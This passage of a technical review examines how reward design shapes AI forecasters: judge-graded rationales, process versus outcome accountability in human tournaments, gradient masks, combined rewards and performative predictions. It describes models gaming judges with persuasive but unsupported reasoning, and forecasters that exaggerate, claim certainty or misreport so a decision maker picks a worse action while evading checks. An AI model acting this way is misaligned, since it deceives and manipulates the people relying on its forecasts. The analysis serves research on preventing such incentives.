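The markers also combine judged reasoning with resolved outcomes, because GPT-4o gave the marks but the regression used outcomes to weight them. A judge without outcomes to learn from must decide how much each pattern matters, and human judges did this badly.

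### What human raters liked

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated thousands of rationales from 1 to 5 on usefulness and on how well they applied the tournament's training. The researchers compared these ratings with marker scores whose weights came only from earlier seasons. They repeated the comparison on a separate study of 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025. Participants in that study rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts.

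| Rationales | Measure | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,190 from the 2014–15 season | Markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 42,809 from 2025 | Markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The raters in the earlier season gave higher ratings to longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating but at −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. The raters also favored rationales that cited facts. These did tend to accompany more accurate forecasts, but the raters gave cited facts too much weight. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings once the other patterns were taken into account.

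The raters mostly knew which patterns were good and which were bad, but not how much each one mattered. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to the ratings and another to accuracy, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.06. Rubric writers face the same problem, because a list of sensible criteria does not determine how many points each should earn.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters because, unlike GPT-4o, they could not see each forecast's probability. They therefore could not notice when a rationale argued for 30% but the forecast was 5%. In the 2025 study, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did, even though they followed length more closely than any of the sixty patterns. Those results also make it less likely that GPT-4o was relying on memorized outcomes. Its training data ended in October 2023, well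 before the questions resolved.

### Better causal stories did not give better answers

Language models' forecasts show a similar gap between good reasoning and accuracy. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) scored each forecast's answer, evidence and reasoning separately. They tested six models on 120 resolved questions, usually with a simulated date halfway between a question's opening and its resolution. They filtered out articles published after that date and excluded questions that had opened before a model's training data ended.

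In some settings the models also had to draw a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which caused or prevented others. After each question resolved, another AI system built a reference graph for scoring. A model's reasoning score was the share of the five most important reference events that also appeared in its own graph, with dates no more than a week apart.

| Setting | Correct answers | Key events found |
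|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | |
| Memory and a causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| Search and a causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% |

Search made the biggest difference, adding about 10 percentage points to accuracy. When models that searched were also asked to draw a graph, they gave causal reasoning the team could score, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The fall could be partly chance, since all the models answered questions from the same small set. Still, all six did worse with search and the graph than with search alone.

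A graph helps a model list relevant events and identify whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. Chi and colleagues think the difficulty lies in the next step, weighing those events against each other to reach a probability. For example, one day before resolution, GPT-4o found 12.6% of the key events, almost as many as Gemini 3 Pro's 13.3%, but it answered 66.9% of questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 79.6%.

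Correct answers tended to come with better evidence. When models searched and drew graphs, 62.6% of the sources behind correct answers also appeared in the reference evidence, compared with 48.0% of those behind incorrect answers. Correct answers also came with slightly more of the key events (10.8% against 8.0%). Without the graph, the difference in sources almost disappeared (63.7% against 61.5%). When DeepSeek V4 Flash drew graphs, its incorrect answers had the higher share of matching sources, though the samples for individual models are small.

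These scores probably overstate how well a real judge could do. The reference graphs explain an outcome that had already happened, so a forecaster who expected that outcome may have listed more of the same events. A judge working before resolution would not know which events would matter. Human reviewers also found factual errors in 23% of the 492 graph events they checked, and accepted 68%.

Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, report a much closer link between judged reasoning and accuracy. They tested models on numerical series such as electricity use and share prices, and found that the models whose reasoning was graded higher also made smaller errors. But this compares different models, and a stronger model is likely to write better explanations and also forecast better. The benchmark's reference explanations also benefited from hindsight. The system that wrote them could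 look up events from the forecast period, and it revised its explanations, up to a limit, when the resulting forecasts failed to beat a simple baseline.

### An experiment with human forecasters

None of these studies changed what the forecasters were rewarded for, but Chang and colleagues did in the last season of the IARPA tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or both. Participants worked alone or in teams and could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone first took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught guidelines such as looking for comparable past events and reviewing past mistakes.

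People in the outcome group received a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved. Those in the process group received a monthly score out of 100 and were told that their accuracy would not count. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of their rationales, the same ratings that later turned out to favor length. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three seasons, including updating often and linking to sources. The third group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

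A separate group was held accountable for neither. Its members were recruited separately and had no training, so comparing them with the other groups is less reliable. The table gives the Brier score of each group's averaged forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its last column shows how often reading a rationale led another forecaster to change a prediction.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average | Readings that changed a forecast |
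|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Neither | 0.411 | |

The process group's combined forecasts were less accurate than the outcome group's (p < 0.001). The gap between individuals was smaller and depended on the measure. It was barely significant for Brier scores and absent for the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions from early in the season. Those in the outcome group then became more accurate, probably because they were learning from their results.

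Process accountability may still be better than none, since the group accountable for neither process nor outcomes did worst. Its lack of training is unlikely to explain this, because another untrained group that was accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, about the same as the trained one.

Readers gained more accuracy in total from the process group's rationales because those rationales persuaded them to change their forecasts more often. Each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the rationale, and across all groups, readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time. Grading a forecaster's explanations could help in the same way if people use them to make their own predictions.

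Chang and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of each system. The outcome group had quicker feedback, about three scores a month, and a process group with more detailed advice might have done better. The process group also knew how its questions had resolved, so its members could learn from outcomes even though they weren't scored on accuracy. A model trained only on a judge's grades would not have that information.

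### When the signs of good reasoning become the target

In all three randomized groups, people who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them had the least accurate forecasts. This could happen if using the guidelines is partly a sign of other traits, such as care or knowledge of the subject. Careful people may look up base rates more often, but paying everyone to mention base rates will not make everyone equally careful.

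A simple model of training shows how this could affect a language model. Suppose each update makes an answer more common in proportion to its advantage. The average level of any trait t, such as length or accuracy, then changes by

change in average t = η × Cov(t, R),

where R is the reward, η is the size of the update and Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly the trait and the reward vary together. If each trait is measured in standard deviations, it moves in proportion to its correlation with the reward.

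The human ratings from 2014–15 correlated at 0.62 with length and 0.07 with accuracy. If a model's answers varied in the same way, the first update would increase length about nine times as much as accuracy. A judge could correct for length, but the same calculation applies to any other trait it overweights.

Later training updates could go worse, because the correlations between features of the reasoning and accuracy can change. A person who writes that governments dropped similar tariffs in 20% of cases has usually counted some cases, so the sentence is evidence of research. A model rewarded for such sentences can learn to write them without counting anything. If it does, they would appear in every rationale and no longer distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

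### A model that learned to sound thoughtful

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a judge's grades to train Qwen3-8B, but on chess puzzles rather than forecasting. The model had to analyze the possible moves in a position before choosing one. GPT-4o-mini graded the analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The reward combined these grades with a score for the quality of the chosen move.

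The resulting analyses often read like someone thinking out loud. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini was rewarding a hesitant, self-questioning style as a sign of careful thought, whether or not the claims about the position were true. They then had two other models grade the analyses on the same four qualities, giving them a chess engine's assessment of each position. The table compares those grades with those for two other versions of Qwen3-8B.

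| Reward | Average grade from GPT-4o (1 to 5) | Average grade from Gemini 3 Flash (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Good moves only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Good moves and GPT-4o-mini's grades | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Good moves and claims checked against a chess engine | 3.42 | 3.50 |

Training a model on one judge's grades did not produce reasoning that the other judges preferred. GPT-4o graded its analyses lower than those of the model trained only on good moves, and Gemini graded the two about the same. A model trained by checking its individual claims did much better, but it had first learned a fixed format for its analyses, which may have raised its grades.

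This is a warning about model judges, but only indirect evidence about forecasting. The paper does not report how often the judge-trained model chose the best move, so its play may not have suffered. Its reward also included the quality of the move, which should have limited any harm to its play. The most successful version needed a chess engine to check claims such as a side's chance of winning, and nothing comparable can check a claim that trade talks double the odds of a deal.

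### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here trained a forecasting model on judged reasoning alone. The tournament data show what correlates with accuracy in people's writing, but those people were not writing for GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues changed the incentives for people rather than models, and those people could also see how their questions had resolved. The chess model learned from a judge and from the quality of its moves at the same time.

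The missing experiment would train several copies of one model on the same questions and articles. One copy would learn only from a judge's grades for its rationales, and another only from the Brier score. A third would learn from grades shuffled among its answers, to show how much changes when the reward carries no information. The judge model's training data would need to end before the events, since otherwise the judge might recognize the right answer and reward it. Researchers would also need to set the rubric's weights without using outcomes, which were used to set the weights for the Explanation Quality Markers.

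What the experiment tests would depend on whether the judge could see the model's probability. If the probability were hidden, the experiment would test whether better reasoning leads to more accurate probabilities without rewarding them directly. If the judge could see it, the model might just learn to match the judge's own forecasts. Running both versions with a weak judge and a strong one would help separate these effects.

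The researchers would save each model at regular intervals and test it on questions that resolved after training. Each time, they would measure its Brier score, its grades from the training judge and from a second judge not used in training, and whether better-graded forecasts were still more accurate. About a thousand test questions should be enough to detect an improvement as large as the one from Brier training in the 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, which used 965.

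If accuracy and both judges' grades rose together, that would be the best evidence yet for process rewards in forecasting. If only the training judge's grades rose, the model would have learned only to score well with that judge. The human data suggest that accuracy might instead improve while the model drops its worst habits, then level off or fall as its grades keep rising. In that case, a developer could use the judge early in training and stop when accuracy no longer improved, but would need some resolved questions to tell when that happened.

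## What each reward does to written reasoning, and rewards that combine them

Training on an outcome reward changes how the model reasons in writing, even though the reward doesn't grade the rationale. GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a high-scoring forecast makes each sentence before it more likely, whether or not that sentence improved the forecast.

Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and the model misreads an article and raises its forecast from 50% to 60%. If the event happens, the misreading lowers the Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.16. If it doesn't, the penalty rises to 0.36. The penalty is equally likely to fall by 0.09 or rise by 0.11, so the misreading raises it by 0.01 on average, a tenth of the usual change on one question. Training discourages the misreading in the long run, but reinforces it about half the time.

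The Brier score also doesn't require the forecast to follow from the rationale. Two rationales that end at 20% earn the same reward, even if one counts past cases and the other argues that a deal is certain. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding single results can lead to "outcome-rationalizing reasoning", in which the model learns to write explanations that fit the results it saw in training but may not reflect what the evidence supported at the time. A developer could test whether the rationale produced the forecast by changing a base rate in it from 20% to 60% and letting the model finish the answer. If the forecast barely moves, the model wasn't relying on that part of the rationale.

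### Football forecasts and a less noisy target

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied both problems with a model that gives the probability, at any point in an NFL game, that the team with the ball will win. They first rewarded each forecast with its Brier score against the final result, and the model's calibration got worse.

A game's result is a single draw from the probability the model is trying to estimate, so it is a noisy target. All the forecasts made during a game share that result, so one upset penalizes sensible forecasts throughout the game. Training on the final probability also made the model's arguments incoherent when it reasoned in writing before answering.

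To reduce the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced the result with the past win rate of teams in similar game states. Suppose teams in some position have won 70% of the time. Under a squared penalty against the result, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.08 better than 0.7 when the team wins and 0.32 worse when it loses, for an average of 0.04 worse. Under the same penalty against the win rate, it scores 0.04 worse every time, which keeps the average incentive the same but removes the luck of individual results.

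This target also avoids the overconfidence that standard GRPO causes by dividing by the standard deviation. When the target is a fixed win rate, the forecast closest to it wins every comparison, so the division does no harm.

Turtel and colleagues trained well-calibrated forecasters on single results after leaving out the division, so training on single results does not always fail. Football may be harder because so many forecasts share one result, but the algorithm can matter as much as the training target.

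### Keeping the reward off the reasoning

Singh and colleagues protected the reasoning in two ways. In direct prediction, the model gives a probability without writing any reasoning first. With a gradient mask, the model still reasons in writing, but the reward acts only on the forecast. A policy-gradient update adds up a contribution from each word, and the mask multiplies each contribution by 0 or 1:

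change in weights ∝ sum over words of (mask × advantage × direction that makes the word more likely).

The mask is 0 for the reasoning and 1 for the probability. A lucky result can then make the model more likely to give the same probability again, but it no longer directly reinforces the reasoning that came before the probability.

The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the win-rate reward alone, without human labels or examples to imitate. The version that predicted directly, without writing any reasoning, became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. With the mask, the model's forecasts still followed from its written reasoning, while ordinary training on written reasoning did not preserve this.

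The 7-billion-parameter model, the frontier model and a tabular estimator (a statistical model working from the same game data) all had the same Brier score. The market did slightly better, which the team attributes to information from the live game that the others did not have. The frontier model was less well calibrated, so to get the same score it must have been slightly better at telling likely wins from unlikely ones, unless the difference in calibration was too small to affect the score.

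The tie with the tabular estimator is expected, because a forecaster scored against a past win rate does best by reporting that rate, even if it has information the rate leaves out. If the past rate is 70% and the model's own estimate has dropped to 50% because the quarterback was just injured, the reward is still highest for reporting 70%. The model learns to copy the target, as it does when the target is a judge's probability. This target is better than most judges' probabilities because it comes from counting resolved outcomes.

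But counting requires many similar cases. A win rate of 70% estimated from 100 independent games has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Defining the game state more broadly gives more games to count, but it mixes situations that differ. Xu and colleagues also note that grouping similar states leaves some noise in the reward. Football has decades of games to count, but a developer would find few close precedents for a decision about US tariffs on India.

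A mask also cannot guarantee that the reasoning stays the same, because the same weights produce the text and the number. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, saw the text change in small models that wrote a short rationale and then gave a probability to each possible answer. Training rewarded the probabilities by Brier score and gave the rationale no reward. A separate penalty kept the model's wording close to the original model's.

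The team then removed the penalty. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model checked proposed answers to mathematics problems, the share of its rationales that ended without the required answer marker rose from 3% to 55%. Its accuracy still rose, from 79.2% to 83.0%. On general-knowledge questions, one of three training runs almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than the letter of its answer. Written reasoning can therefore get worse even when no reward acts on it, and accuracy may not reveal the change.

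A developer who only wants better probabilities can correct a model's forecasts afterwards without changing the model. Xu and colleagues describe a separate calibrator that reads text and adjusts the probability. It outperformed fine-tuning a model for forecasting. They recommend comparing the two approaches with the same data and computing budget, since an improvement attributed to training may come from fixing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could remove.

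### Does a reward for reasoning need to be proper?

Gao and colleagues also tested rewarding the rationale. They first trained the models' answer probabilities, then added a second stage that rewarded each rationale with the Brier score of the probabilities that followed it. On the general-knowledge and mathematics-checking tasks, none of twelve comparisons showed a significant improvement over the first stage.

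Those questions have one right answer, so a reward for correct answers and a proper score are both highest when the model is certain of that answer. To separate the two rewards, the team ran a follow-up with questions people disagreed on. For each item, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. If they split 60, 30 and 10, the expected Brier reward is highest when the model gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected reward for sampling an answer that matches one person's label is highest when the model always picks the most common label.

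The team expected the Brier reward to produce probabilities closer to the human split. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from that split over three runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

| Second stage of training | Distance from the human labels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0673 |
| More training of the probabilities, no reward for the rationale | 0.0675 |
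| The same, plus a Brier reward for the rationale | 0.0649 |
| The same, plus a sampled-answer reward for the rationale | 0.0628 |

The improper reward did slightly better, but only in two of the three runs. An interval that allowed for differences between runs included zero, so the experiment shows no robust difference between the rewards. After the first stage, the model gave almost the same probabilities whatever rationale it had written, so a reward based on those probabilities could barely distinguish one rationale from another. Gao and colleagues think this is the likely reason the experiment found no robust difference.

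Using a proper scoring rule still mattered for the probabilities, which the Brier score trained in both versions. On general-knowledge questions, models trained with standard GRPO to give correct answers were at least 99% confident in 61 to 69% of their wrong answers. Models trained with the Brier score were that confident in at most 1.2% of theirs.

Rewarding the reasoning did seem to improve accuracy in one case. The team continued training the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the mathematics-checking task, using a reward for correct answers that acted on both the rationale and the answer. The model reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 78.7% after the same amount of further training without rewarding the rationale. But it gave 71% of its wrong answers with at least 99% confidence, compared with 6% when the rationale was not rewarded. The reward may have improved accuracy on this task because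 reasoning can settle whether a calculation is right, whereas it can rarely settle a forecast.

All of these models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved future events. A large model that searches for evidence may reach very different probabilities after different lines of reasoning, which would give training larger differences in reward to learn from.

### Adding a judge to the outcome reward

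Some researchers want to combine the two rewards, using outcomes to correct the probability and a judge to improve the reasoning. Lee and colleagues, who proposed judges as a supplement to outcome rewards, point out that outcome training already includes simple rewards for reasoning. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model on Polymarket questions in 2025, they reduced the reward if Chinese text appeared in its English reasoning. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the event. It also doesn't change the incentive to report an honest probability, because the deduction is the same whatever probability the model reports. But it doesn't check whether the model interpreted its source articles correctly.

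Lee and colleagues also suggest asking about related events. A model forecasting an election might also have to predict whether a candidate will lead the October polls. For the tariff question, a developer could ask whether the two governments will announce new talks. Suppose one model gives talks a 50% chance and puts the chance of dropping the tariffs at 35% with talks and 5% without. Another gives talks an 80% chance and puts the chance of dropping the tariffs at 22% with talks and 12% without. Both models forecast 20% for the main question, so they get the same reward on it. If talks really have a 50% chance, the expected Brier penalty on the subquestion is 0.25 for the first model and 0.34 for the second.

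Subquestions can therefore test part of the reasoning against outcomes instead of a judge's opinion. They may also resolve sooner than the main question. Lee and colleagues propose letting a language model write the subquestions, either using only what was known on the forecast date or using hindsight to pick events that turned out to matter. Hindsight makes leakage more likely, because a forecaster asked about an obscure meeting can guess that it took place.

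There is little evidence so far that combining the two signals improves forecasts. The judged quality of reasoning correlates somewhat with accuracy, but in a study by Chang and colleagues, the combined forecasts of people held accountable for both process and outcomes were less accurate than those of people held accountable for outcomes alone.

### What adding the rewards does to honesty

Adding a judge can change which probability earns the most reward. Suppose the judge also grades the number, by taking off marks for its distance from the judge's own probability j. If the outcome is y and the judge's part has weight w, the reward for a report of p is

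R = −(p − y)² − w(p − j)².

A forecaster with credence q expects −q(1 − q) − (p − q)² − w(p − j)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

p = (q + wj)/(1 + w).

The best report is a weighted average of the forecaster's credence, q, and the judge's probability, j. With q = 0.3, j = 0.6 and w = 0.5, it is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The table shows how the best report changes with the weight, w. The last column gives the extra expected Brier penalty, calculated from the forecaster's credence, for moving the report toward the judge's probability.

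| Weight on the judge | Best report | Added Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.040 |

The resulting forecast is dishonest but may be more accurate. If the forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, the judge by 20, and their errors are independent, the best weight is 10²/20², or 0.25, which reduces the typical error to about 9 points. But a developer can get the same benefit by training the forecaster on outcomes alone and then averaging its forecast with the judge's. That keeps the honest forecast visible, and the developer can reduce the judge's share as the forecaster improves.

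If the judge sees only the rationale and gives it a grade g, the reward becomes

R = −(p − y)² + wg.

Once the model has written the rationale, g is fixed, so the best report is the model's honest credence. But the model also chooses which rationale to write. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, one rationale gets a grade of 0.6 and leads to a forecast of 0.3, and another gets 0.8 and leads to a forecast of 0.5. With w = 0.5, the first earns 0.09 on average, while the second, more persuasive rationale earns 0.15 despite its worse forecast.

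A model could do better still by writing the persuasive text and then reporting 0.3, which earns 0.19. The forecast would be honest, but the text wouldn't support it. The judge could prevent this by taking off marks when the two don't match, but it would have to see the forecast to do so. The model would then again have an incentive to move its forecast toward what the judge thinks the text implies.

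Giving the reasoning grade a small weight, w, limits the damage to forecast accuracy. An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty. If grades run from 0 to 1, a rationale that scores 0.1 higher makes up for that error unless w is below 0.1.

A gradient mask could also separate the two rewards by applying the grade only to the words of the rationale and the Brier score only to the number. If thorough rationales happened to end in a forecast of 40%, a judge who liked thoroughness would no longer directly reinforce that number. But the model would still have to forecast from whatever text the judge preferred, and outcomes would not directly correct that text.

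### Multiplying the two rewards

A developer might instead multiply the rewards so that a model needs both a good rationale and a good forecast. This fails with the usual Brier reward, which is never above zero. If a model forecasts 0.7 and the event does not happen, its Brier reward is −0.49. Multiplying by a rationale grade of 0.9 gives −0.44, while a grade of 0.2 gives −0.10. The worse rationale gets the higher reward because its lower grade shrinks the penalty.

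The outcome part therefore has to be positive. Adding 1 to the Brier reward puts it between 0 and 1:

R = g × [1 − (p − y)²].

The same two rationales now earn 0.46 and 0.10, which is the right order. If the grade doesn't depend on the number, the expected reward is g[1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²], and the honest report is still best whenever g is above zero. The log score has no lower limit, so adding a constant would fix it only if the developer also capped how extreme a forecast can be.

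Even with a positive outcome term, the grade can easily outweigh accuracy. If an event has a 30% chance, an honest forecast with a grade of 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632 on average. A forecast 20 percentage points off with a grade of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Poor rationales also weaken the incentive for honesty. At a grade of 0.2, that 20-point error lowers the average reward by only 0.008, compared with 0.04 under the Brier score alone.

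*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies an outcome reward by a reasoning reward to train reward models, not forecasters. Each model reads two answers to a request, lists reasons for preferring one, and chooses between them. The outcome reward is 1 if the choice matches the human choice and 0 otherwise.

The team had found that models often made the right choice for the wrong reasons. In one example, people preferred a set of advertisements that kept to a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set but gave none of the four reasons people had listed. It gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. The larger o3 made the same choice and gave three of the four reasons, but the two models would get the same reward if it depended only on the choice.

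The team grades the reasons by comparing the model's list with a human one, giving more credit when matching reasons come early. Suppose the human list has four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match ones on it. All of the model's reasons up to the first match are correct, and two thirds of those up to the second match are. The grade is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. The model earns 0.42 if it also makes the right choice and nothing if it doesn't.

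This training improved both the model's choices and its reasons. Accuracy reached 87.1% on one benchmark for reward models and 82.0% on another, 3 and 7 points higher than when training rewarded only the choice. The share of human reasons that the model reproduced rose from 25% to 37%, but it fell under choice-only training.

This system relies on two things that forecasting lacks. The people who wrote the reasons could see both answers and check which one kept to the limit, whereas experts would have to list the reasons for a forecast before the event, without knowing which would matter. The system also multiplies by a 0 or 1, which suits a choice between two answers but not a probability, so a forecasting version would need to use a positive, strictly proper score instead.

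## When a forecast can change what happens

The Brier and log scores reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't change the event's probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption often fails. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast can put off investors. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophical term "performative utterance", meaning a remark that is itself an action, such as a promise.

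In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's probability, p, that a certain bank will suffer a run, and its readers' withdrawals make the chance of a run depend on what it prints:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the printed forecast is 30%, the chance of a run is 24.6%, and if it is 70%, the chance is 71.8%. The forecast and the actual chance agree only at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each is a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after its own effect on the event is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a forecaster who reports one still believes the report after making it.

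They call a report performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its influence is counted. In the bank run example, the performatively optimal report under the Brier score is a forecast of 100%, which is not a fixed point. This forecast raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, so its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore announce that a run was certain.

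Honesty alone would not settle what the newspaper should print, because all three fixed points are honest but lead to very different risks for the bank. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, imagines several AI labs asking a forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious. The forecaster predicts that most of them will speed up. Each lab then speeds up to avoid being left behind, so the forecast comes true mainly because the labs believed it. A forecast of caution might have come true in the same way.

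Some events have no accurate forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast above 50% is wrong because the wave doesn't happen, and any forecast of 50% or below is wrong because it does. No forecast is accurate here because the officials' response changes abruptly at 50%. If the event's probability changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the probability it leads to.

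### A worked case

Suppose some voters like to back the likely winner, so a published forecast affects an election. When the forecaster reports p, the leading candidate's chance of winning is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7).

Adding 10 percentage points to the report adds 2.5 points to the candidate's chance. The only fixed point is 0.7. The expected Brier penalty is

E(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.525 − 0.8p + 0.5p².

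Its derivative is p − 0.8, so the best report is 0.8, or 80%. The candidate's chance is then 72.5%, so the report is 7.5 points too high.

This is because the expected penalty is the event's uncertainty, q(1 − q), plus the squared error of the report, (p − q)². Here q is f(p), so the report changes both.

| Report | Candidate's actual chance | Uncertainty | Squared error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
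| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.1994 | 0.0056 | 0.2050 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0.2100 |

The forecaster who exaggerates from 0.70 to 0.80 loses 0.0056 through inaccuracy but gains 0.0106 because the election has become more predictable. If the forecaster exaggerates from 0.70 to 0.90, the loss and the gain are equal.

A warning usually makes an event less likely, because people who expect a danger take precautions. If the influence in this example were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the best report would be 66.7% and the event's actual chance 70.8%. A forecaster scored on warnings about a likely danger would do best to understate it, so that fewer people took precautions. For a danger with a fixed point of 30%, it would do best to overstate the risk, which would make the danger less likely. Influence can therefore be welcome. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020),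 in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a collision alarm, which is useful because drivers respond by making its prediction false. But the Brier score rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable, whether or not people want that outcome.

### How wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every smooth strictly proper score, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. If the way the forecast influences the event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that any such fixed point is the best report is zero.

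For a yes-or-no question, the result follows from the convex function G that defines each proper score. A forecaster who reports p now expects G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, or how much the event's probability changes per unit change in the report. For the Brier score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the error in the election example is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. The error disappears only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50%.

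If the best report is 0 or 1, the right side gives an upper limit on the size of the error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar limit for any number of outcomes:

error ≤ influence × (steepness of G) / (curvature of G).

On yes-or-no questions, this limits the error to half the influence under the Brier score and to about 0.22 times the influence under the log score. In the election example, the best report is about 0.77 under the log score, compared with 0.80 under the Brier score. The next table uses the Brier score and the same fixed point of 0.7 but varies the influence.

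| Influence | Best report | Event's actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.2095 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.2050 |
| 0.375 | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.1500 |

When a forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, it causes little distortion, but the distortion grows faster than the influence. Once the influence reaches 0.375, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

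With two outcomes, a developer can shrink the error by choosing a score for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the developer likes. Keeping it within one percentage point when the influence is 0.25 requires a K of at least 25. But the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″, so with K = 25 it is about 500 times as large at 75% as at 50%, and about 270,000 times as large at 75% as at 25%. A model trained on this score would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. The Beta(8,8) score that Turtel and colleagues tested was far less uneven, yet training on it produced a noticeably worse forecaster than training on the Brier score did.

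Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of accuracy has the same drawback, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Such a score still favors some fixed points over others. In the bank-run example, the exponential score is highest near the 90% fixed point, so a nearly honest forecaster would choose the forecast that makes a run most likely.

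Even this solution fails when there are three possible outcomes. When a forecast's influence on the outcome is small, every proper score still allows situations in which the report with the highest expected score has an error at least proportional to that influence.

The team calculated how large the errors might be with five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random ways for a forecast to influence an event and computed the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them (the other calculations took too long). They did this directly, without using a model. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the actual ones, was 0.100, the same as wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. On average, the best report was 0.152 away from the fixed point. These figures don't estimate the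 error in ordinary forecasts, because these forecasters had much more influence than most real ones would, about 0.56 on average judging by the trend in the results.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

People often ask for forecasts to choose between options, which gives the forecaster a different kind of influence. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker asks for the chance of success under each of two actions and takes the one with the higher forecast. The first action would succeed half the time and the second a quarter of the time.

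An honest forecaster reports a 50% chance of success for the first action and 25% for the second. The decision maker takes the first, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and still reports 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second, which halves the chance of success. The forecaster's expected penalty falls to 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

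This lie is harder to catch than the exaggeration in the election example. Nobody takes the first action, so the forecast of 20% can't be checked against an outcome. The forecast for the second action was accurate, and such forecasts would pass a calibration test.

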